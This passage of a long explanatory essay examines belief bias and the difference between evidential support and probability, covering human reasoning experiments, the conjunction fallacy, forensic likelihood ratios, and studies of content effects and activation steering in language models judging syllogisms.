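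Belief had no effect on memory for good arguments. For inconsistent ones, it raised confidence by only 0.24 points on a six-point scale, from the statements that agreed least with a participant's beliefs to those that agreed most. Memory therefore cannot explain why belief affected ratings of both kinds of argument equally. People may still have drawn on their own knowledge while reading and remembered which evidence they had supplied themselves.

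### Skill, training and instructions

Stanovich and West (1997) developed a test of how well people can judge arguments independently of their beliefs. Participants first gave their opinions on 23 topics. They then read short exchanges in which someone made an argument, heard an objection and replied to it. Participants rated the quality of the reply, and Stanovich and West compared these ratings with those of experts (eight philosophers, according to Deans-Browne and colleagues).

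They used regression to estimate how closely each participant's ratings followed the experts' ratings and the participant's own beliefs. Both predicted the ratings, but belief was the better predictor, according to Deans-Browne and colleagues' summary. As with the later experiments, this comparison depends on the materials. If the replies had varied more in quality, the experts' ratings would probably have predicted more.

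Wolfe and Kurby report that people whose ratings followed the experts' more closely were less influenced by belief. This seems to conflict with their own finding that good reasoners were as biased as others, but the method may explain part of the conflict. Regression weights are often standardised, so they measure each influence relative to how much a person's ratings vary overall. Suppose belief moves two people's ratings by the same number of points, but one of them also responds strongly to the quality of the argument. Her ratings vary more, so belief accounts for a smaller share of the variation and she appears less biased. Wolfe and Kurby's criterion does not have this problem, although their arguments were also much simpler.

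Training in logic does not reliably remove the effect either. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) tested liberals and conservatives on political syllogisms, which should be answered without relying on knowledge of politics. In the first study, 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 arguments, assuming the premises were true. With each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale, the odds of accepting a conservative conclusion rose by a factor of about 1.5 relative to the odds of accepting a liberal one. The pattern held for both valid and invalid arguments.

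The second study gave 1,489 participants a lesson in logic and four practice problems with feedback, then asked them to judge arguments in more natural language. In one, Judge Wilson believes that people have the right to end the life of any living thing that is not a person, and that a fetus is a person. She concludes that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus. Her conclusion doesn't follow, because her first belief concerns only things that are not persons. Participants judged just 53% of such arguments correctly, and still favoured conclusions that matched their politics.

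The effect was small, however. On a scale from −3 to 3, each step towards conservatism raised ratings of arguments for conservative conclusions by 0.06 points and lowered ratings of arguments for liberal ones by 0.07. A third study, of 1,109 people chosen to represent the US population apart from moderates, found a clear effect only for conservative conclusions. Gampa and colleagues warn against using these results to decide which side is more biased, because the arguments may not have divided liberals and conservatives equally. It is also impossible to determine from the second study how much the lesson helped, since everyone received it.

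A specific instruction may work better than a general one. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave people with firm views on the death penalty studies supporting and opposing it. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Asking people to be fair did little, but asking them to "consider the opposite" reduced the bias.

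That question works well for judging a study's methods, which can stay the same while the result changes. It needs to be adjusted somewhat for arguments, because a reason that supports a conclusion usually doesn't support its opposite. A reader can instead ask whether she would accept the same kind of reason for a conclusion she rejects. For instance, someone inclined to accept a celebrity's opinion as support for abortion rights could imagine a celebrity of similar standing who opposes them.

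### Bias or background knowledge

Everyday arguments usually lack the clear standard of correctness that syllogisms have, so a link between people's beliefs and their ratings of the arguments is harder to interpret. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues acknowledge that such a link is not necessarily irrational.

Hedrih reports that in Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments on each topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. Because the text was almost identical, Hedrih concludes that prior belief produced the ratings.

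But the same evidence can support one conclusion better than its opposite, and people can reasonably disagree about which. In one inconsistent argument, the evidence was that abortion protects women's bodily autonomy and that it promotes the idea that human lives are disposable. A reader who cares more about autonomy should find that this evidence, on balance, favours legal abortion. She will therefore rate the version with that conclusion higher, and she probably supports legal abortion because of the same values.

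Many of the claims in these experiments are about what the law ought to be, so the likelihood ratio is an awkward standard. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a crime statistic should change our belief about a law's effects, but not to decide how to weigh bodily autonomy against the life of a fetus.

Even for factual claims, people can disagree about what the evidence shows because they hold different views of the alternatives, as Anna and Ben did with their pennes. One of Deans-Browne and Singmann's good arguments cited a gun homicide rate in the United States 25 times the average for 22 other high-income countries. Suppose two readers both put the chance of such a gap at 90% if stricter gun laws would save many lives. One puts it at only 30% if that claim is false, so her likelihood ratio is 3. The other thinks poverty and gangs could explain most of the gap and puts it at 75%,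 so his ratio is 1.2. He rates the argument lower and is also less likely to believe the claim, but he has not counted his prior twice.

A third reader might agree with the first about both probabilities but still call the argument weak because he opposes gun control, which would be belief bias. An experimenter who collects only beliefs and ratings cannot tell him from the second reader.

Trust in sources raises the same difficulty, since a Republican and a Democrat may reasonably disagree about how much Joe Biden's opinion is worth. Such disagreement probably explains little of the effect in the 2024 experiment. If it explained much, belief should have mattered more for authority-based arguments than for the others, and the researchers found no sign of that.

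Background knowledge is a less plausible justification for students' judgments in Wolfe and Kurby's experiments. Almost nobody would think that the number of males in violent programmes has much bearing on whether those programmes cause violence. Belief shifted the criterion without detectably changing sensitivity, so students must have accepted more of these irrelevant reasons when they agreed with the claim. This is the clearest evidence of belief bias among the experiments with everyday arguments, but it comes from single sentences on two topics.

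For richer arguments, experimenters would need to ask each person for both parts of the likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing this evidence supposing the claim is true, and the chance supposing it is false. Even then, the answers might be biased. A reader who attributes American gun deaths to poverty and gangs may have thought of those explanations only because he disliked the conclusion.

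## Asking people for support and for probability separately

When someone rates an everyday argument, we often can't tell whether they are rating its strength or the probability of its conclusion. An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by asking for both ratings. Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) did this in *Judging the probability of hypotheses versus the impact of evidence*, using arguments for which they could calculate the correct answers. They use "impact" for what we call "support" here.

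Tentori's later chapter, *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, describes the method. The researchers first asked 100 male and 100 female undergraduates at University College London whether, for instance, they had a driving licence, could ski, liked cigars or had freckles. The replies showed how common each characteristic was among men and among women. The researchers then paired each of 28 hypotheses, such as "X has a driving licence", once with the evidence that X was a male student and once with the evidence that X was a female student, which made 56 arguments.

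A new group of students from the same university judged all 56 arguments twice, 7 to 10 days apart. For each argument, they estimated the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence and the impact of the evidence on the hypothesis.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in a group of 100 male and 100 female students, 40 men and 10 women support a football team, while 82 men and 78 women have a driving licence. A male student is much more likely to have a licence (0.82) than to support a team (0.40). But learning that a student is male doubles the odds that he supports a team and multiplies the odds that he has a licence by only 1.14. The researchers balanced their arguments so that probable and improbable hypotheses received positive, neutral and negative support equally often. Someone who gave the same answer to the questions about support and probability would therefore have done badly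 on at least one.

The students' judgements of impact were closer to the values calculated from the survey than their judgements of probability were, and changed less between the two sessions. Their impact judgements also predicted the direction of their errors about probability, as we would expect if they based their probability judgements partly on their sense of the support.

Impact may have been easier to judge here than probability. To judge impact, a student needs to know that football is more popular among men than women, but to judge probability she also needs to know how popular it is. Still, Tentori's chapter cites earlier experiments in which people judged impact accurately with urns of coloured balls, where knowledge of student life was no help.

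### Why Linda seems likely to be a feminist bank teller

The best-known evidence that people judge support when asked about probability comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. Between 80% and 90% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

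Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that people who make this mistake typically rely on a sound judgement of support. The invented figures below, for 10,000 women of Linda's age, show how that could happen.

| Group | Women | Women who fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist bank tellers | 20 | 4 |
| Other bank tellers | 80 | 2 |
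| Everyone else | 9,900 | 1,188 |

Of the 1,194 women who fit the description, six are bank tellers, and four of those six are feminists. So the probability that Linda is a bank teller is about 0.5%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is about 0.3%.

Ranking the statements by support reverses their order. The description fits 6% of bank tellers and 12% of other women, a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller from 1% to 0.5%. It fits 20% of feminist bank tellers and about 12% of all other women, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, so it raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.2% to 0.3%. Someone who ranks the statements by how well they fit the description will put the feminist bank teller first.

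The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The description multiplies the probability of "bank teller" by one factor, here about 0.5, and the proportion of feminists among bank tellers by another, here about 3.3 (from 20% to 67%). It multiplies the probability of "feminist bank teller" by the product of the two. Whenever the second factor is greater than 1, the longer statement therefore scores higher than the shorter one on this measure. Crupi and colleagues prove that their account holds for other measures of support too.

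People might also have misunderstood the question, as Mary Henle suspected they did with syllogisms. In a list that includes "bank teller and feminist", a reader could take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. A reader could also take "probable" to mean "believable", or misread "and". To prevent these misreadings, researchers added "bank teller and not a feminist" to the options, offered real money for correct bets on future events, and reminded people that both events had to happen for the bet to pay. According to Tentori's chapter, these precautions made the fallacy less common, but most people still committed it.

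### Testing the explanation

The statement that Linda is a feminist is both probable, given her description, and well supported by it. So it is unclear which of these makes people prefer the longer statement. Tentori, Crupi and Russo separated them in four experiments published in 2013, which *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* summarises. In one, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, then chose the most probable of three statements:

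- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants thought the degree was stronger evidence that the person gave music lessons than that the person owned an umbrella. They also thought owning an umbrella was more probable, since nearly everyone has one. Of those who wrongly chose one of the two longer statements, 83% chose the one about music lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person could ski and 21% that the person had a driving licence. These results are hard to explain with theories that say people average the probabilities of the two parts, because more people should then choose the statement with the more probable addition.

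Doctors make the same mistake in their own field. In a study the chapter describes, 82 experienced internists read about a man with chronic anaemia whose red blood cells were of normal size. They ranked "thalassaemia trait and alcoholism" above "thalassaemia trait" in 68% of cases and above "alcoholism" in 60%, and 49% of them ranked the combination above both. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited blood condition, typically makes red cells smaller, and alcoholism typically makes them larger, so a normal size counts against either one alone. Together, the two effects could cancel out and explain the result. The doctors were right that the evidence supported the combination, but wrong to rank it as more probable than either condition.

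But support does not seem to explain every case. Schupbach (2008), in *Is the Conjunction Fallacy tied to Probabilistic Confirmation?*, tested the three conditions that Crupi and colleagues had proposed for the fallacy. He found cases where people committed it although not all the conditions were met, and others where all three were met but people tended not to commit it. Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation*, replied that these results, properly interpreted, do not undermine their account, and offered new data. Schupbach's cases rule out the claim that support is the only cause of the fallacy and always produces it, but they are compatible with the weaker claim in Tentori's chapter that support is a major cause.

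Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) also failed to find the expected link. In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, they gave 80 students and staff at an English university five problems, including Linda and the violinist. The participants rated the probability of each statement from 0 to 100, then judged how far the evidence supported it. Their judgements of support were not significantly associated with how often they committed the fallacy. But the researchers had chosen additions that the evidence supported in every problem, so they were comparing different amounts of support. The 2013 experiments compared a supported addition with one that had little or no support, and there might still be a large difference between those two kinds of addition.

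The umbrella may also seem irrelevant, because people who have just read about someone's violin degree expect to hear about music. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, varied whether the added statement was relevant to the conversation while keeping its probability and support the same. People committed the fallacy more often when the statement was relevant. Relevance could therefore account for some of the preference for music lessons, though the finding doesn't show that support has no effect.

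### Black circles and white triangles

In experiments about people and diseases, participants draw on years of background knowledge, so it is hard to know exactly what they believed. Mangiarulo and colleagues avoided this problem by using simple shapes, like the circles and triangles in their earlier example.

They showed 104 students in Trento sets of 23 to 48 figures for three or four seconds. The computer then drew one figure from the set, revealed one feature, such as its shape, and asked the student to predict the other, such as its colour. Each correct prediction earned them €0.15. The students had little chance of counting the figures, because they would have had to keep four totals without knowing which they would need.

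The researchers designed the sets in pairs with the same posterior probability but opposite support. For example, a triangle might have a 60% chance of being black in both sets. Learning that the figure was a triangle raised the probability of black from about 39% in one set and lowered it from about 78% in the other. A student who considered only the posterior probability would choose black equally often in both.

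The students instead favoured the answer the evidence supported. The table shows how often they chose it, and how often they chose the less probable answer when there was a correct answer.

| Features shown | Chose the supported answer | Errors when support and probability agreed | Errors when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 57% | 33% | 48% |
| Pattern and shape | 59% | 30% | 49% |
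| Direction and curvature of lines | 63% | 27% | 53% |

When support and probability conflicted, students performed at about chance level. They had no earlier opinions about the figures, and the figures contained all the information they needed.

But the students did not favour the supported answer in every condition. In the first experiment, they chose it 70% of the time when they learned the colour and predicted the shape, but only 45% when they learned the shape and predicted the colour. Mangiarulo and colleagues suggest that shape was less noticeable than colour, so students who learned only the shape mostly ignored it and guessed the colour that had seemed more common. This would lead them away from the supported answer, because when two answers end up equally probable, the supported one must have started out less probable. In the third experiment, where the features were more evenly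 matched, the two rates did not clearly differ (64% and 61%).

The experiments show that support can affect a judgement of probability even when the person is trying to judge only probability. Nobody asked these students to rate support, so we can't tell from the results whether they could have reported it accurately.

One possible reason is that support and probability usually go together, so people who confuse the two will often be right. Support may also be more stable than probability. For example, a positive test might favour an infection by the same factor in two towns, even if the infection is much more common in one. Someone who remembers the factor can use it in both towns, but the final probability from one town would be wrong in the other.

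### Why not with contentious arguments?

The London students judged support fairly accurately, whereas people's ratings of political arguments depend heavily on whether they agree with the conclusion. These findings are compatible. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they let support distort a judgement of probability. Belief bias is the reverse mistake, and the same person could make both. The London students may even have had some belief bias. We could test this by checking whether they rated impact higher for more probable hypotheses when the actual impact was the same. There are at least three possible reasons why they still did better than people rating political arguments.

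One possible explanation is that the material was neutral, since few people care whether an unknown student has freckles. But belief bias also occurs when nothing is at stake, as with the syllogism about roses, so a lack of strong feelings cannot be the whole explanation. It may matter more that the students had no fixed opinion about X and had to think about how common something was.

There is some evidence that beliefs interfere with this kind of reasoning even on dull subjects. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* (2023) describes an experiment about catching a cold. Participants thought an open window made a cold more likely and a daily orange made it less likely. Their estimates of posterior probabilities were accurate 40% of the time in believable scenarios and 26% in unbelievable ones. However, the experiment tested how belief affects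 judgements of probability, not judgements of support.

Another possible reason is that the London students answered two explicit questions. Someone who can say separately that a conclusion is probable may feel less need to express this by rating the argument highly. Edwards and Smith's students were told to rate only how far the conclusion followed, and they still favoured arguments they agreed with, so clear instructions about a single question are not enough. But those students had nowhere to record their view of the conclusion while they rated the argument. To test whether a second question helps, an experimenter could give everyone the same contentious arguments and ask half of them for both judgements and half for strength alone. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

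The third possible reason is that people do better when they know the relevant statistics. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2010), in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, tested this by varying how certain the probabilities were. People's ratings of impact agreed with formal measures of support when the probabilities were certain, but departed from those measures systematically when they were uncertain. This could be part of the trouble with an argument about gun laws, where nobody can tell the reader exactly how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. But exact statistics can't be essential, because the London students had to rely on their own impressions of their fellow students.

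### Likelihood ratios in court

Forensic examiners in several jurisdictions separate support from probability. An examiner who compares a suspect's DNA with a trace from a crime scene reports a likelihood ratio based on how rare the DNA profile is. The examiner leaves the prior to the court, which hears the alibi, the witnesses and the rest of the case. If the examiner gave a posterior that allowed for a confession, a court that had also heard the confession might count it twice.

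Suppose the trace has a partial DNA profile shared by 1 person in 10,000, and the suspect has it too. A match is certain if he left the trace and has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if an unrelated person did. The examiner can therefore say that the match is 10,000 times as probable if the suspect left the trace as if an unrelated person did, and this number is the likelihood ratio.

A juror may take this to mean "it is 10,000 times as probable that the suspect left the trace as that someone else did". That is a statement about posterior odds, and it may be badly wrong. If 100,001 people could have left the trace, and nothing else points to the suspect, his prior odds are 1 to 100,000. Multiplying by 10,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Counting gives the same result. About ten of the other 100,000 people should have the same profile, so the suspect is one of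 about eleven who match.

Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, or the transposed conditional. The juror has mistaken the probability of a match if the suspect is not the source (1 in 10,000) for the probability that he is not the source if there is a match (about 91%). The two figures are nearly equal when the prior is 50%, because the prior odds are then 1 and the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. Someone who makes the mistake in effect assumes, before considering the DNA, that the suspect is as likely as not to have left the trace.

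The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match as worthless because ten other people would also match. The match cuts the number of possible sources from 100,001 to about 11, which is strong support. A juror who calls the evidence weak because the suspect probably didn't leave the trace is judging support by probability, as people do in belief bias. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy uses the strength of the support to judge how probable the claim is, as people seem to do with Linda.

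Courts also have to combine the DNA with other evidence. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* takes a Bayesian approach, in which each new item revises the probabilities. If the suspect's coat matches fibres at the scene, and this independent evidence has a likelihood ratio of 200, his odds rise from 1:10 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%, while the examiner's figure for the DNA stays at 10,000.

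That figure does depend on the alternative the examiner considers, as Anna's and Ben's did with the pennes. If the other possible source is the suspect's brother, who might have a 1 in 200 chance of sharing the profile, the likelihood ratio is only 200. Laboratory mistakes can lower the ratio too. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between profiles that don't match, the probability of a reported match with an unrelated person rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the likelihood ratio of the report falls from 10,000 to about 900. A report to a court therefore needs to state which alternative the examiner considered and whether the figure allows for error.

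Even a clear report of support may lead people to the wrong probability. A forum post, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, quotes the abstract of *When good evidence goes bad*. In that paper's first experiment, people who read weak evidence for an outcome of a public policy judged the outcome less likely than people who read no evidence, yet when people judged the same evidence separately, they said it was supportive. A juror told that a footprint gives "weak support" to the prosecution, with a likelihood ratio of 3, might likewise become less convinced of guilt, although the footprint should triple the odds.

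Jurors could have a sensible reason for reacting this way. A juror may assume that the prosecution has presented its best evidence, and take a weak item as a sign that it has nothing better. She would then be drawing a conclusion from the prosecution's choice of evidence as well as from the footprint, while the examiner's likelihood ratio covers only the footprint.

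## Language models judging syllogisms

Researchers who test language models for belief bias have mostly used syllogisms, because a syllogism's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is true. They usually use the term "content effects" for any influence of an argument's subject matter on judgements that should depend only on its form. Belief bias is the content effect caused by how believable the conclusion is.

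The first demonstration came from a Google DeepMind team led by Ishita Dasgupta and Andrew Lampinen, who released a preprint in 2022 and published a version with newer models in 2024. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), they wrote new syllogisms because the well-known ones might have been in the models' training text. They used 48 with believable conclusions and 48 with unbelievable ones. Half of each set were valid. They also added versions with invented words. They gave the same problems to people and to five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

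All five models and the people were more accurate when belief supported the right answer, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its logic. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied mostly on content. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised valid arguments well but were worse at rejecting invalid ones.

Lampinen and colleagues got a different result with an easier task, in which models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The models were usually right, and the believability of the conclusion had no detectable effect on their accuracy. But they were less confident when the conclusion conflicted with common knowledge, giving their chosen answer a smaller lead in probability over the alternative.

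### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models available in 2025. They started with 40 syllogisms adapted from psychology research, including the one about roses needing water. They made three more versions of each by replacing the terms with nonsense words, switching the order of the premises, or doing both.

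Twelve of the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Four of the most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, had gaps below 2 points, while Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 46.9.

These figures are hard to interpret because only 38 of the 160 syllogisms had believable conclusions. Those 38 apparently come from just 19 different arguments, each with its premises in two orders. Poddar and colleagues counted the other 122 as unbelievable, although 80 of them were nonsense. From their totals we can work out how many syllogisms were of each kind:

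| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 18 | 58 |
| **Invalid** | 20 | 64 |

Logic and belief agree for the 18 valid arguments with believable conclusions and the 64 invalid arguments whose conclusions are not believable. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of these 82 right (78%), but only 20 of the 78 arguments where logic and belief conflict (26%). This accuracy gap of 52 points would appear without any belief bias, and a model that always answered "valid" would have a gap of −52 points.

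More generally, a model that ignored belief would have a gap of

**52.4 × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted)**

Llama 3.2 3B rejected 98% of the invalid arguments but accepted only 16% of the valid ones, so its general tendency to call arguments invalid would produce a gap of about 43 points. The table shows the same calculation for some of the other models.

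| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Gap expected without belief bias | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | 42.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0% | 29.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | 23.1 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −24.6 | −13.7 |

Across all 14 models, the expected gaps average 6.9 points, so most of the reported 10.8 points could come from how readily the models answered "valid" in general. Poddar and colleagues argue that their measure avoids the problems with older measures of belief bias, partly because the models gave yes-or-no answers. But yes-or-no answers are still affected by how readily a model answers "valid".

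Belief still seems to have had some effect. Twelve models had a larger gap than expected, though not the same twelve as before. Gemma 3 27B seemed to have a reversed bias, but its gap was less negative than expected given how many arguments it accepted. The remaining differences may understate belief bias because they mostly compare believable conclusions with meaningless ones rather than unbelievable ones.

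The results for the strongest models are more reliable, because those models were nearly always right. They probably didn't just remember published examples, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions of an argument, including those with nonsense words, 99% of the time.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

These experiments show that belief affects models' verdicts, but not how. To find out, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) examines the internal workings of ten openly available models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models have 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

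The study used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. One valid argument with a false conclusion was "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats." The study measured the effect of plausibility separately for valid and invalid arguments and averaged the two, so a general tendency to answer "valid" could not produce an effect by itself. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer in one word, it accepted 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 61% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, the rates were 32.5% and 2%. The average difference was about 35 points, and it fell to about 10 when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

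To find out how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues used its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer, or stage of processing, as it reads a text. The method had four steps.

1. **Find a direction for validity.** They recorded the activations just before the model answered "valid" or "invalid". At each layer, they averaged the activations for arguments it called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow pointing from "invalid" to "valid".
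2. **Find a direction for plausibility.** They gave the model the conclusions on their own, asked whether each was true, and subtracted the average for "false" from the average for "true".
3. **Check that the directions affect the answers.** They added the validity direction to the activations when the model was about to answer "invalid", and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This is called steering. In the early layers it changed almost no answers, but in some late layers it reversed nearly all of them. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.
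4. **Compare the directions.** They calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows.

In the layers where steering worked well, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models examined most closely. For comparison, the validity direction's similarity to the directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another was only between −0.17 and 0.13.

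Part of the overlap between validity and plausibility could come from the method, because the researchers grouped arguments by the model's own verdicts, which favoured plausible conclusions. Of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid in one-word answers, 67% had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The average difference between these groups would therefore include some plausibility even if the model represented validity separately. But the grouping can't explain all of the overlap, because the overlap was about as large when models reasoned step by step and plausibility had little effect on their verdicts.

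The strongest evidence is that adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while a model judged validity often reversed its verdict, and doing the same with the validity direction often reversed its judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this worked on more than three-quarters of the examples in at least one layer. In the smallest Qwen 3 model, it worked on about half.

Steering alters only a model's activations and leaves the words of the argument unchanged. It shows that shifting the activations along the direction that separates "true" from "false" is enough to change the model's verdict about validity. Verdicts alone could not have shown this, because a model might favour plausible conclusions for another reason, such as misreading surprising premises, and give much the same answers.

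This does not show that plausibility normally affects verdicts in this way. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so the two directions may overlap because both include a general tendency to approve. The comparison tasks don't rule this out, since neither involved approving a claim. A better comparison might be a judgement such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

Steering also does not settle whether believing a conclusion makes the argument for it seem stronger or lowers the standard for accepting that argument. Experiments with people left this question open too.

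Models whose two directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an effect about 5.6 points larger, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 10 points. But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without clearly changing the similarity, so overlapping representations are not enough to produce a large bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only the activations just before the answer, so they could not see how the written reasoning reduced the bias.

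It is also unclear why the overlap develops. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in the training text are also sound, so the text gives models few examples of valid arguments with false conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote the text, or may rely on believability because it helps them predict text that is mostly believable.

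### Attempts to reduce the effect

If validity and plausibility overlap inside a model, steering might separate them. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the truth task from those for the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from about 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was plausible.

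In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built their steering direction by comparing activations from correct answers with activations from mistakes caused by content. They tested eight smaller models on a set of about 16,000 syllogisms. With the best steering strength for each model and no worked examples in the prompt, the content effect in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 31 to 14 and accuracy rose from 78% to 85%. In Gemma 2 9B, the content effect fell from 8.5 to 1.9, but accuracy also fell slightly. Two models did not improve at any strength.

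The best setting for some models was negative, pushing activations away from those that had accompanied correct answers. This suggests that the direction did not simply represent better logic. Valentino and colleagues found that reversing the direction shifted accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, as a change in the criterion for calling an argument valid would.

They therefore developed a method that chooses which way to steer the model for each argument. It finds the stored examples with the most similar activations and checks whether most of them are valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points in models that had not responded to ordinary steering. But the stored examples are labeled with the correct answers, so this step is itself a trained validity classifier, and some of the improvement may come from the classifier rather than from removing bias. The benefits carried over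 only partly to other kinds of reasoning.

In 2026, SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, included a task on separating content from form. Teams had to judge syllogisms in English and 11 other languages, and some of the syllogisms contained irrelevant premises. The organisers ranked entries on both accuracy and content effect.

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters in place of its terms. A simple program then looked up whether the resulting form was valid. This method had perfect accuracy and no content effect on the basic task, in English and across the 12 languages. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also reported a perfect score with a lookup table.

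Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on examples with abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96.3% accuracy. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation. This training reduced the content effect, but the models scored only modestly. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined five model-based judges with a program that solves problems in formal logic.

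Small differences between these scores mean little. The English test had about 190 problems in four groups, so one mistake could change a group's accuracy by about 2 points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that such data may not distinguish a real content effect from noise.

The organisers' measure also includes any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Suppose a model accepts 90% of valid arguments and rejects 70% of invalid ones, however plausible their conclusions are. It would have a "content effect" of 10 even though content didn't affect its answers.

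### What a small gap means for longer arguments

The strongest models in these tests could judge the validity of short arguments almost perfectly, even when the conclusions were absurd. Learning from human text therefore doesn't make belief bias unavoidable, at least when the task is only to judge validity.

But a model that is nearly always right can only have a small gap in accuracy, so a small gap does not show that belief has little influence. Suppose a believable conclusion lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation compared with an unbelievable one. A judge with a sensitivity of 4.65, who is right about 99% of the time, would have a gap of about 1.4 points, while a judge with a sensitivity of 1 would have a gap of about 17 points. A model that judges syllogisms accurately could therefore show much more bias on arguments it judges less accurately.

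Results from Muhamad and colleagues fit this pattern. When Gemini 3 Flash judged English syllogisms directly, its accuracy was 98.4% and its content effect was 2.1. With irrelevant premises added, accuracy fell to 95.8% and the content effect rose to 5.0. With both irrelevant premises and several languages, accuracy was 87.0% and the content effect was 7.3. The samples are small and come from one model, but they suggest that the effect can grow when the relevant premises are harder to find, as they often are in a long argument.

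The perfect scores were possible because replacing a syllogism's terms with letters doesn't affect its validity. Everyday arguments also lack this feature. Judging an argument about gun laws requires estimating how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were false, which takes background knowledge that would be lost if the terms were replaced with letters. The judge has to use this knowledge without counting their prior belief in the conclusion twice.

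Raters often have to score or compare arguments as well as accept or reject them. The sentences about puddles and seas showed that belief can lower a model's confidence without changing its answer, and belief could affect a score in a similar way. In people, belief bias with formal arguments did not predict belief bias with informal ones. None of these experiments tested whether it does in language models.

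## Language models grading worked solutions

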